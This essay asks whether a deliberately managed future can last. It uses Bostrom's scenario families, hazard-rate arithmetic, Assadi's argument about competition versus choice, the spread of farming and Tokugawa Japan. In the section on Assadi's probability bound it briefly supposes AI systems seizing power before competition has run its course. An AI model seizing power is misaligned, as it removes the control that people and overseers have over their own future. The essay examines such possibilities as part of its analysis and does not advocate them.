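# Whether a managed long-term future can last without stagnation or a post-human transition

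## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers, economists and futurists have long disagreed about whether a social order can last for thousands or millions of years and stay roughly as its members want it. Most past societies changed through processes that nobody directed, such as migration, war, invention and differences in birth rates. Some writers hope humanity will reach a stable, well-governed order and keep it. Others expect any such order to decay from within or give way to something no longer human.

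The two expectations form a dilemma. An order that suppresses competition also removes a check on bad government. In his handbook chapter *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how that check used to work. When one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others went on developing and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A single world authority would have no such rivals, so its mistakes could pile up for centuries. An order that permits competition keeps the check, but whichever states, firms, sects or machines grow fastest come to make up most of the world, and after enough rounds of competition the founders might recognise very little of it.

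### Terms

A *managed future* is a long-term future in which institutions choose and maintain the world's main features instead of leaving them to uncontrolled competition. For example, a world council might set the size of the population and license every new technology for ten thousand years. A managed future can still include some competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that firms can compete for customers and politicians for votes inside a future that people have chosen, as long as somebody set up the contest for a purpose. He contrasts a chosen future with an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The essay *the choice transition* similarly contrasts unchosen forces with "deliberate steering", and requires steering to be farsighted enough to anticipate how later forces will interact.

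*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, has become very likely to persist for a very long time. John Adams expected something like it for the United States when he wrote in 1787 that its institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years" (quoted in Assadi). The term is neutral and applies to a lasting tyranny as much as to a lasting good constitution.

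*Stagnation* is a lasting halt in the growth of knowledge, technology and income. A country has stagnated if its farmers use the same ploughs and earn the same living as their ancestors did twelve generations ago, and no change is expected. *Decay* is a gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its work and adapt, and it may end in collapse. A tax office is decaying if it needs more clerks every decade to collect the same revenue. Stagnation and decay often appear together in arguments about the far future, but a stagnant society could in principle keep functioning equally well for a very long time. Anyone who predicts that it will collapse therefore needs a reason beyond the stagnation itself.

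In a *post-human transition*, beings very different from humans replace them as the main inhabitants or decision-makers. This would have happened if, for example, minds running on computers outnumbered people and held government office.

*Selection pressure* is the tendency of types that grow or win faster to make up a rising share of the whole, whether or not anyone wants it. Bostrom's short chapter gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has grown even though many members leave. *Value drift* is an unplanned change over time in what a person, society or machine aims at. A charity founded to feed the poor has drifted if its third generation of trustees cares mostly about the buildings. Assadi writes that whole societies can drift because people die and their successors often disagree with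 them.

Keeping a society's conditions fixed may give selection more time to change it. Bostrom argues that if present conditions lasted long enough, people with a strong desire for big families would become more common, and population would eventually press on the food supply, as Malthus predicted. Assadi argues similarly that technology now changes too fast for any institutional practice to win out completely before the conditions that favoured it disappear, and that a slowdown would give selection that time. Halting technology is perhaps the most obvious way to keep a world as it is, but on this reasoning it would remove one source of change while giving selection longer to act.

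### Four families of scenario

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts humanity's possible futures into four families.

In the *extinction* family, humanity dies out without successors. This family does not include transformation into a new species. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls and recovers in a cycle it never escapes. In a *plateau*, technology levels off near or somewhat above its present level, and the human condition goes on indefinitely. In *posthumanity*, technological or economic development radically changes that condition, either gradually or suddenly.

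Bostrom's threshold for posthumanity is lower than the phrase "post-human transition" suggests. A population above one trillion would be enough, as would a life expectancy above 500 years or near-complete control by most people over what their senses receive. A world of recognisable human beings who live to 600 therefore counts as posthuman, even though nothing has replaced them. Some futures he classes as posthuman could still be managed by people.

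Most hopes for a lasting human order are hopes for a plateau, which Bostrom thinks is unlikely. He quickly dismisses a plateau near today's level, because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition in the middle of exceptionally rapid change. He considers a later plateau at greater length and looks for something that could cause it. A posthuman condition seems physically possible. If the technical difficulty of reaching it consists of many steps that are each feasible, that difficulty would only delay it. To prevent it permanently, something would have to block every route, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence.

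The remaining possibility is that humanity decides to stop developing technology beyond a certain point. Bostrom lists what such a decision would need. Enough people would have to want it, despite the momentum of research. It would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years or more. The means of enforcing it must also not create a posthuman condition themselves, as worldwide mind control or total surveillance might. This last requirement brings back the dilemma, because tools powerful enough to keep a society from changing may also be powerful enough to make it posthuman.

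Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if research does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where the sand lands determines which corner fills first, but with enough sand the whole box fills. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. A defender of managed futures could therefore argue that a society might know how to remake its members and still forbid it. Such a society would depend on its institutions to enforce the prohibition long after the knowledge had become easy to obtain.

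At the end of the paper, Bostrom writes that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the human condition throughout. Recurrent collapse will end with probability one, he writes, unless the chance of breaking out of the pattern falls towards zero fast enough. He considers plateaus similar but thinks they have "a bit more staying power", because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis. His example is a very stable political system that relies on surveillance and population control and chooses to preserve the status quo. The plateau he thinks most likely to last is therefore a managed but unattractive one.

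In one sense the argument from time proves very little, because the chance of staying in any state without a break can only fall or stay level as the period grows. That is true of posthuman civilisations too. The argument's force depends on whether the chance falls towards zero or levels off above it. That in turn depends on how the yearly risk of leaving the state changes. Bostrom suggests that for posthuman civilisations the yearly risk of extinction may drop substantially once humanity has developed certain critical technologies and founded self-sustaining space colonies, and that the risk of slipping back to a human condition may drop as well. He does not make a similar case for plateaus in any detail. The difficulty of making a ban on technology permanent is a reason to treat them differently, though not a conclusive one.

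Ten years later fourteen authors, two of them from Bostrom's institute, reached a similar conclusion. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) divides the future into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical expansion, and concludes that over the long term civilisation will probably "either die out or transform". It cites the frequency of major extinction events in the Earth's history, the pace of present change, and earlier upheavals such as agriculture and industrialisation. It also concedes that it may underestimate the durability of the status quo, and that the boundaries of the status quo are a matter of interpretation. On a strict reading, today's civilisation is not a continuation of the one that existed thirty years ago. A stricter reading makes the prediction of transformation more likely to be right, but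 less informative for anyone who wants to preserve only a few things, such as human rule or a particular set of rights.

### The arithmetic of persistence

The *hazard rate* is the chance that something still in existence ends during the next year or century. If an order faces a hazard of h in some period, it survives that period with probability 1 − h. Its chance of surviving many periods is the product of these probabilities: (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃), and so on.

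At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a constant hazard of about one in 1.4 million per year.

Now suppose the hazard is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that. This order starts out slightly riskier than the other one, whose hazard of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% a century, but it has about an 81% chance of never ending. Its hazards of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never add up to more than 20%. Whenever the sum of the hazards is finite and no single hazard reaches 100%, an order has some chance of lasting forever. If the hazard instead falls more slowly, from 10% in the first century to half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. The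 order is then certain to end at some point, though perhaps only after an immense time.

| How the hazard behaves | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 59% | 37% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

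The familiar claim that every order ends therefore assumes that the hazard does not fall fast enough. The word "forever" also needs care. In the table's middle row, the order is certain to end eventually but has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting a million years, which is all that most defenders of a managed future could ask. Baum and colleagues expect the warming Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, which would limit any order confined to the planet.

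These patterns are hard to distinguish using historical evidence. The two falling hazards are identical for the first 200 years, and after a thousand years the chances of survival differ by only seven percentage points. Under steady halving, an order that had lasted 2,000 years would face a hazard of about one in ten million over the next century. No record of past states could establish a figure that low, so anyone who claims such safety has to argue from how the order works.

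One such argument is that power helps its holders keep it. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for the possibility that short periods of entrenchment turn into longer ones. His example starts from a world government whose leaders entrench themselves. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates, as a personal judgement, that events of this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, so a good part of the long-term outcome may soon be settled. If Joseph Tainter's theory of collapse is right, however, the hazard can also rise with age. As Bostrom summarises the theory, societies solve their supply problems by adding bureaucracy, armies and infrastructure, the returns on each addition shrink, and societies that fail to scale back eventually collapse.

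An order can also end in more than one way, and the risks combine. Suppose the risk of decay follows the halving hazard in the last row of the table, but every century also carries a separate 2% chance of a post-human transition. The chance of lasting 10,000 years then drops from 81% to about 11%. Over long periods, the chance of lasting depends almost entirely on the risk that does not shrink. This makes the dilemma hard to escape, because a measure that lowers the risk of transformation, such as a ban on rival powers, may also keep the risk of decay from falling.

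Ten cases bear on whether anyone can lower both risks at once. Four come from history and living societies: the spread of farming, Tokugawa Japan, the lifespans of old states, and the Amish. Two are arguments about the modern world, one from shrinking populations and the other from Francis Fukuyama's idea of an end of history. The last four are proposals. The first is the *singleton* of Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. The second is institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people do. The third is a long period of reflection before any irreversible choice, and the fourth is a permanent order of markets and democracy. The same three questions apply to each case: what kept the order in place, what put pressure on it,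 and what ended it or would end it.

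## How farming spread whether or not people wanted it

Until about 12,000 years ago, people everywhere lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Some then began to farm, and over thousands of years nearly all of humanity came to depend on farming. Assadi uses this as his historical example of competition overriding choice. He argues that nobody decided to end foraging and that most people would probably have kept it if they had had a say. If he is right, a way of life can last a very long time and then disappear without its followers ever rejecting it.

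### From larger harvests to more farmers

Farming produces more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering does, so it supports a larger population. When growing populations of farmers came into conflict with foragers over land, their numbers helped them win. The foragers then moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and each of these outcomes left farmers with more of the land.

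Farming could spread this way without anyone wanting a world of farmers. Farmers only had to want food for their children, and foragers who disliked farming might still conclude that they needed it to keep their land. A band that refused to farm could keep its way of life only until its neighbours wanted its land. To stop the spread, foragers across whole continents would have had to agree on a ban and enforce it, and they had no means of doing either.

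A small advantage would have been enough. Suppose that farmers make up 1% of a region's people and that their numbers grow 0.1% a year faster than the foragers'. After 1,000 years they are still less than 3% of the population. After 5,000 years they are about 60%, and after 10,000 years more than 99%. In most centuries, people would have noticed little change.

### The health of early farmers

Whether people would have chosen farming depends partly on how it affected them. The geographer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that farming was not really a mistake because nobody chose it, but he accepts that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

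Most of the evidence comes from skeletons, and much of it concerns height, because hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The exceptions included some regions that took up wet-rice farming. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in central and southeastern Europe. They report impaired growth after farming began, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

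Height also depends heavily on genes, and Europe's first farmers had different ancestors from its foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's heights and found that predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived. Skeletons might therefore be shorter because genetically shorter people had moved in, which would make them weak evidence about childhood conditions.

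To separate the two explanations, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied the bones and DNA of 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and used the DNA to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic effects on height that researchers have estimated in modern Europeans. After accounting for these scores, early farmers were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. A gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. The gap then narrowed steadily through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

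This result is suggestive but fragile. The sample had only 23 foragers, and the genetic scores explained about 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader control for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, a difference that could more easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.12). They regard that control as an overcorrection, because ancestry and genes for height overlap, but they still advise caution. They also report a contrary finding by Cox and colleagues, who studied more than 1,000 skeletons and a largely separate set of more than 1,000 genomes. In that study, foragers and early farmers had similar heights and similar genetic scores.

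Genetic predictions of height also conflict. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, predicted slightly lower or less variable heights for Danish foragers than for the farmers who followed, the reverse of the trend in the Iberian paper. They warn that genetic scores based on modern people apply less well to such distant populations.

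A deeper objection to almost any study of ancient health is that archaeologists see only the dead, who were probably sicker than people of the same age who survived. Bone damage also takes time to develop. A frail child who dies within a week of falling ill can leave a clean skeleton, while a stronger child who survives the same illness carries the marks into adulthood. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons, as *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains. Bioarchaeologists have called this the *osteological paradox* since Wood and colleagues described it in 1992. Researchers can partly address it by estimating how a given kind of damage relates to the risk of death, but not by comparing the share of damaged skeletons before and after farming. Height data may be biased in a similar way, since the children who would have become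 the shortest adults may have died before growing up.

*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds smaller bodies alongside growing populations and shorter intervals between births when farming arrived in the central Mediterranean. One explanation it considers is that farmers' bodies put energy into reproduction at the expense of growth. If so, farming could spread because it raised births, even while individuals fared worse. This matters more to the argument about competition than exactly how much smaller people were, because selection pressure depends on how fast a group grows rather than how well its members live.

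Health plausibly declined in many places, though the size of the decline is uncertain. Height also isn't evidence of what people preferred, since some may have accepted a poorer diet in return for more children or a settled home.

### Replacement and mixing in Europe

How farming reached new places also matters. If foragers mostly copied it from their neighbours, they had at least some choice, even if fear of those neighbours influenced that choice. Ancient DNA has shifted the debate about Europe strongly towards migration. Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began to move into the continent about 8,600 years ago.

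Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the farmers' advance from Anatolia through the Balkans into central Europe. They tested six models of how farmers and foragers mixed, comparing the simulated genomes with DNA from 67 prehistoric people. In the best-fitting model, mixing increased locally over time after the farmers arrived. The farmers' effective population (roughly, the number of breeding people that would explain their genetic diversity) was about five times that of the foragers, which fits the claim that farming supported more people.

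The claim about victory in conflict has weaker support. Tsoupas and colleagues infer that competition between the two groups was limited, and note that farmers and foragers coexisted for many generations, in some places for thousands of years. But this estimate covers only the northwestern part of the route, because the model fixed competition at full strength in the southeast. Competition in such a model also means one group's effect on the other's numbers, whether through killing or crowding, so farmers may have taken over much of Europe simply by populating it.

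Denmark had a more abrupt transition. Allentoft and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 100 people who lived there over a span of 7,300 years. The foragers stayed genetically much the same for about 4,500 years and kept foraging for more than a millennium after farming reached central Europe. Farmers then arrived about 5,900 years ago and replaced most of the population, with little genetic contribution from the locals. About 1,000 years later, migrants with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced those farmers just as quickly.

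More than 90% of Britain's ancestry was replaced later, between about 2500 and 2000 BC. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* accepts that figure but points out that it does not explain what happened socially and culturally. DNA shows who left descendants, but war, disease and a difference in birth rates might all leave a similar genetic pattern.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that farming was often slow, partial and reversible. Some of the genetic evidence fits this gradual picture. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC, and repeated mixing over three millennia. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* finds that forager ancestry in Iberia rose from about 9% to 20%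 after first contact. Farming communities absorbed many foragers, or their children, instead of simply driving them out.

The objection is strong against a story of rapid conquest but weaker against the argument from selection, because selection can work through small advantages over long periods. A community that gives up farming changes the long-run outcome only if its farming neighbours do not then outgrow it. Graeber and Wengrow's point still shows that people could have real choices for centuries within a process whose eventual result nobody chose. That offers some comfort to someone who hopes to preserve an order for 500 years, but much less to someone who hopes to preserve one for 50,000.

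### Three conditions that could stop competition

Assadi generalises from this case to define an evolutionary future as one that differs persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if those actors could have reached it by bargaining. An evolutionary future, by this definition, can be good or bad.

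In one of his hypothetical examples, space settlers who use all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory would gradually outnumber those who use some for anything else. Even if somebody later gained the power to stop this competition, the competition might already have changed what that person wanted. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent this outcome.

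The first is a **world government**. With a monopoly on force, it could ban practices that give their users a military or economic edge but lead to outcomes people don't want. A world government 12,000 years ago could have restricted farming to a few valleys. Bostrom's proposal in *The Future of Human Evolution* relies on a similar concentration of authority. National elites might create a world government by gradually ceding power to global institutions, or one country might impose it by conquest. Assadi notes that industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A comparable leap by a country that already had 15% might give it nearly all of the world's output.

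A world government would make choice possible but would not guarantee it. It would also have to last, because competition would shape the future after it broke up. Assadi observes that even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny fraction of the Earth's remaining habitable time.

The second condition is **strong multilateral coordination**, in which separate powers agree to forgo an advantage and keep to the agreement. Assadi takes a small example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, states have limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

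Such agreements fail for two main reasons, even among rational parties. Each side may know things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. Both may also be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. If two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land 60 to 40, the stronger country can then use its new land to demand more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or machines that rivals build together to enforce their agreement.

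Technology can also help cheats. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write harmless-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a genuine weapon, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling bombs it still had. Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things, through greater wealth or moral convergence, but Assadi treats that as only a possibility.

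The third condition is a **strong defensive advantage**. If a community can hold off any attacker with little effort, it can ignore its competitors without needing an agreement with them. Some of the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, still live by foraging. Assadi suggests that before ocean-going ships could reach such islands, the sea gave their inhabitants this kind of advantage. But the protection depended on other people's technology, so the islanders couldn't control how long it would last.

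In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may carry groups of galaxies so far apart that none can reach another. A community with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else until then and live as it liked afterwards. But its members would have to put off what they cared about for an immense time, and the competition might change their values.

### A lower bound on the probability

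Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum for how likely an evolutionary future should seem:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not defend particular numbers, but suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The chance that all three conditions are absent is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. To bring this minimum below 1%, someone would have to be more than 99% sure of a world government, for example, or about 79% sure of each condition given the failure of the earlier ones. Assadi mainly concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires some confident belief of this kind.

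The bound holds only if competition must win whenever all three conditions are absent. Let *q* be the chance that it wins in that case, and *r* the chance that it wins when at least one condition is present. Then:

P(evolutionary future) = 0.21 × *q* + 0.79 × *r*

Assadi's bound assumes that *q* is 1. If *q* is 0.5, the minimum falls to 10.5%. The total could still be much higher, because a world government might fail to control competition. With *q* at 1 and *r* at 0.25, the total is about 41%. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out, or AI systems seize power, before competition has had its full effect. A 10% chance of that would reduce the 21% minimum to 18.9%.

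One reason to think *q* is below 1 is that competition might happen to favour things people want, in which case the outcome would not be one that almost nobody would have chosen. Another is that several weak protections might work together. A few moderately effective treaties and a moderate advantage for defenders could perhaps preserve an order, even though neither would count as strong. Assadi is also cautious at one point, writing that it is "difficult to see" how people could avoid an evolutionary future without any of the three.

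The history of farming supports a high value for *q*. On the major continents, all three conditions were absent, and foragers eventually lost nearly all the land that farmers could use. But this is a single transition, and it is famous because the more competitive practice won. A fair estimate would also count the less competitive practices that survived, but nobody has a list of them.

### Why modern life may hide selection pressure

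Assadi acknowledges that many practices survive today even though they seem to be a competitive disadvantage. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them richer. Some religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. On this evidence, people today have considerable freedom to choose how they live, but Assadi gives two reasons why it may be temporary.

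One is that average income is far above what people need to survive, so a society can afford expensive preferences. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Continued population growth could then push it back towards subsistence, and a society close to hunger has little to spare for practices that weaken it. This argument assumes that population keeps growing after income stops growing. Bostrom's example of the Hutterites gives one reason to expect this, but the argument would not apply to a society that reliably limited births.

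The other is the speed of technological change, which cuts each round of selection short. Assadi illustrates this with the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war will be different. Early farming had thousands of years to spread, while industrial society is only about 250 years old. In that time, a practice with the 0.1% annual advantage of the earlier example would grow from 1% of the population to about 1.3%. Historians would struggle to detect such a small change, so the fact that we don't seem to see one today is weak evidence that selection has stopped. It isn't evidence that selection is still at work either, so Assadi's argument has to rest on the mechanism and on older cases such as farming.

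## Tokugawa Japan, a closed order that lasted 265 years

The Tokugawa shoguns, or military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. No forager could have banned farming across a continent, but the shoguns had power over a whole country, and they used it to end the competition among warlords that had kept Japan at war for more than a century. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle in 1600 and became shogun three years later. His successors ruled from Edo, now Tokyo, while the emperor lived in Kyoto with very little authority.

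The shogunate directly administered only part of the country and left the rest to hereditary lords called daimyo, who kept their own armies and collected their own taxes. Steele, Paik and Tanaka count 267 domains just before the shogunate fell, and report that some villages owed 15% of their rice harvest while others owed 70%. To stay in power, the shoguns had to keep any daimyo from growing strong enough to replace them.

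### How the shoguns kept their rivals weak

The shoguns' best-known instrument was *alternate attendance*, which became compulsory in 1635. As Vaporis explains in *Lordly Pageantry* (2005), each lord had to leave his domain and attend the shogun in Edo, usually for a year at a time. His wife and most of his adolescent children lived in Edo permanently as hostages. A lord planning a revolt therefore had to spend about half his time in the shogun's city and put his family at risk. The domains kept more than 600 compounds in Edo. From the early eighteenth century these housed 250,000 to 300,000 people, or roughly 20% to 30% of the city's population.

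The system was also very expensive. SamuraiWiki, an online encyclopedia that cites the historian Luke Roberts, puts the usual cost at 40% to 70% of a domain's annual budget. In 1688 the domain of Tosa spent about 36% of its budget on its Edo mansion and 8% on the journey, and another 26% on repaying merchants' loans. These expenses left lords less money for soldiers. *Sankin Kotai* describes the system as "institutionalized trust" that helped the economy develop, and criticizes most accounts for treating it only as coercion. The two readings are compatible, since a lord whose neighbours also had families in Edo had less reason to arm against them.

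From 1615 each domain could generally keep only one castle, and its lord needed the shogun's permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another ruling family. The shogun could shrink a disobedient lord's domain, move him to another or confiscate all his land.

In the 1630s the shogunate also forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, expelled the Portuguese and suppressed Christianity, which it feared as a rival loyalty. Foreign trade could enrich and arm lords on the western coasts, so the shogunate confined most of it to Nagasaki and admitted only Dutch and Chinese merchants there. Some trade continued through other routes. The domain of Tsushima traded with Korea, for example, and Satsuma with the Ryukyu Islands. The country was less closed than its reputation suggests, but the restrictions made it hard for a foreign power to arm a rebel.

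The status order divided people by birth into warriors (samurai), peasants and townspeople. Most samurai had to live in their lord's castle town and depended on a stipend from him, so they had no land of their own from which to raise troops. Peasants stayed in villages that were jointly responsible for paying tax. Even clothing and hair could mark a person's rank. In 1619 one northern domain forbade commoners to wear certain hairstyles, grow a narrow drooping moustache or carry swords in red lacquered sheaths, according to Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*

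### The claim that Japan gave up the gun

Enomoto's title refers to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese, who had used firearms on a large scale in their civil wars, stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. If he was right, Japan abandoned an important technology and kept it from returning for two centuries. A managed future that forbade dangerous technologies would have to do much the same for far longer.

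Japanese historians reject the claim, and Enomoto summarises their evidence. In 1588, before Tokugawa rule, the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. But his officials cared mostly about swords, which marked a man as a warrior, and let peasants keep guns for hunting animals that damaged crops. Under the Tokugawa, peasants often had more guns than samurai did. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai owned 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

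People largely stopped using guns against each other. The main exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides fired to kill. In most later protests, peasants who brought guns fired them only as signals, and lords generally did not shoot at peasants. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement that a lord could not break without losing legitimacy with his subjects. Fear also helped, since an ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villages also managed their own guns, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

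*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) finds that for much of the period people saw guns as farm tools. That changed in the 1840s, when fear of masterless samurai and other outsiders led people to see guns as weapons.

The corrected story is still relevant to managed futures because the Tokugawa order restricted what people did with a technology without removing it, and relied on lords and villagers who had their own reasons to keep the peace. But the temptation to break the rules was weak, since no lord had much to gain from better guns when there were no wars to fight. Japanese firearms changed little while European ones improved. The case is weaker evidence about whether such rules would survive once somebody could gain a lot by breaking them.

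### Whether the economy stagnated

Perrin also concluded from Japan that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) could not see how laying down firearms proved this. *Population Problems in the Tokugawa Era* (Honjo, 1927) also describes an economy that had stopped growing, but takes a much darker view of it. Honjo wrote that long peace had made people idle, that guilds relied on their privileges and that there was "not enough competition". This is close to the general argument that an order decays once it has removed competition.

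Honjo's main evidence was population. The shogunate began national counts in 1721 and, from 1726, repeated them every six years. It counted 26.5 million people in 1726, 24.9 million in 1792 after a severe famine, and 26.9 million in 1846. The highest count, 27.2 million in 1828, was only about 2.5% above the 1726 count.

These counts left out samurai, court nobles, outcast groups and unregistered people, and some lords omitted children. Honjo thought the true total was two or three million higher. Hayami, in *Population and Family in Crisis*, puts the shortfall at about five million. The population is still almost flat after either correction, because each count left out the same groups.

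The flat total hid large regional differences. Hayami finds that population fell in the north-east, stayed level in the centre and grew in the south-west. The northern province of Mutsu lost about 20% of its people between 1721 and 1786, when cold summers ruined the rice harvest. Yet in the same region the market town of Koriyama-kamimachi grew from 799 people in 1709 to 2,462 in 1868. Hayami argues that it could not have grown so much if economic activity had stagnated.

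A society can also become richer while its population stays the same, so Honjo's figures cannot settle the question without an estimate of income. In *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018) estimated income from several kinds of records. For farming, they started with official assessments of how much rice the land could produce. They used firm figures for 14 regions in the 1640s and 1874, and estimated the years between from records of land-improvement projects. They then checked the results against wages and rice prices, assuming that a 10% rise in real wages increases food consumption by about 5%.

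Few records exist of the total output of crafts and services, so Bassino and colleagues estimated it from population density and the share of people living in towns. They based the estimates on how these figures related to output in Japanese prefectures in 1874, 1890 and 1909. The table gives their estimates of income per head in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices. About $400 a year is bare subsistence.

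| Year | Population of Japan | Income per head, Japan | Income per head, Britain | Japan as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 17.0 million | $667 | $1,077 | 62% |
| 1721 | 31.3 million | $675 | $1,605 | 42% |
| 1804 | 30.7 million | $828 | $2,080 | 40% |
| 1846 | 32.2 million | $903 | $2,997 | 30% |
| 1874 | 34.5 million | $1,011 | $4,191 | 24% |

On these figures, income per head rose by about a third between 1721 and 1846, while it fell in China and India. Bassino and colleagues estimate an average error of 10% in either direction for this period. If the 1721 figure is 10% too low and the 1846 figure 10% too high, income still rose by about 9%. The last row is weaker evidence about the closed order, because foreign trade had resumed by then and probably stimulated the economy.

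The estimate for 1600 is also uncertain. *Demography and Dissidence in Tokugawa Japan* reports population estimates from 6 to 20 million and gives 12 million as the most accurate. If farm output in 1600 was as high as Bassino and colleagues think but only 12 million people shared it, food per head must have fallen steeply by 1721. The growth after 1721 does not depend on the 1600 estimate.

Nearly all the measured growth before 1846 comes from the farm figures. Bassino and colleagues attribute the later growth to rural industry, but their method can hardly detect growth in rural industry. They infer the share of crafts and services in output from population density and the urban share, which barely changed between 1721 and 1846, so the inferred share stays almost constant. If rural industry expanded faster than farming, their estimates are too low.

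Other evidence suggests that it did expand. The shogunate strictly separated warriors from peasants but was less strict about keeping trade and crafts in towns, so villages took up cottage industry. The share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 fell from 12.8% in 1804 to 10.4% in 1874. This probably reflected work moving to the countryside rather than the decline that such a fall would suggest in many countries.

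Markets also grew. A common currency, standard measures, national roads and coastal shipping connected the domains, and rice prices across western and central Japan moved closely with those in Osaka and Edo. In 1730 the shogunate licensed an exchange in Osaka for trading contracts for the future delivery of rice. Alternate attendance added to this commerce because lords had to sell tax rice to pay for their households in Edo.

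The sociologist Ronald Dore estimated in the 1960s that, by 1868, between 40% and 50% of boys and perhaps 15% of girls were receiving some schooling outside the home. Schooling is an imperfect measure of literacy, but these rates were high for a country that had not industrialised.

Tokugawa Japan's economy grew very slowly, but it did not stagnate. At its growth rate from 1721 to 1846, income would have taken about 300 years to double, whereas British income nearly doubled in those 125 years. People in Japan would have had little reason to notice the difference, because very few of them could observe conditions in Britain.

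### From Perry's ships to the Meiji reforms

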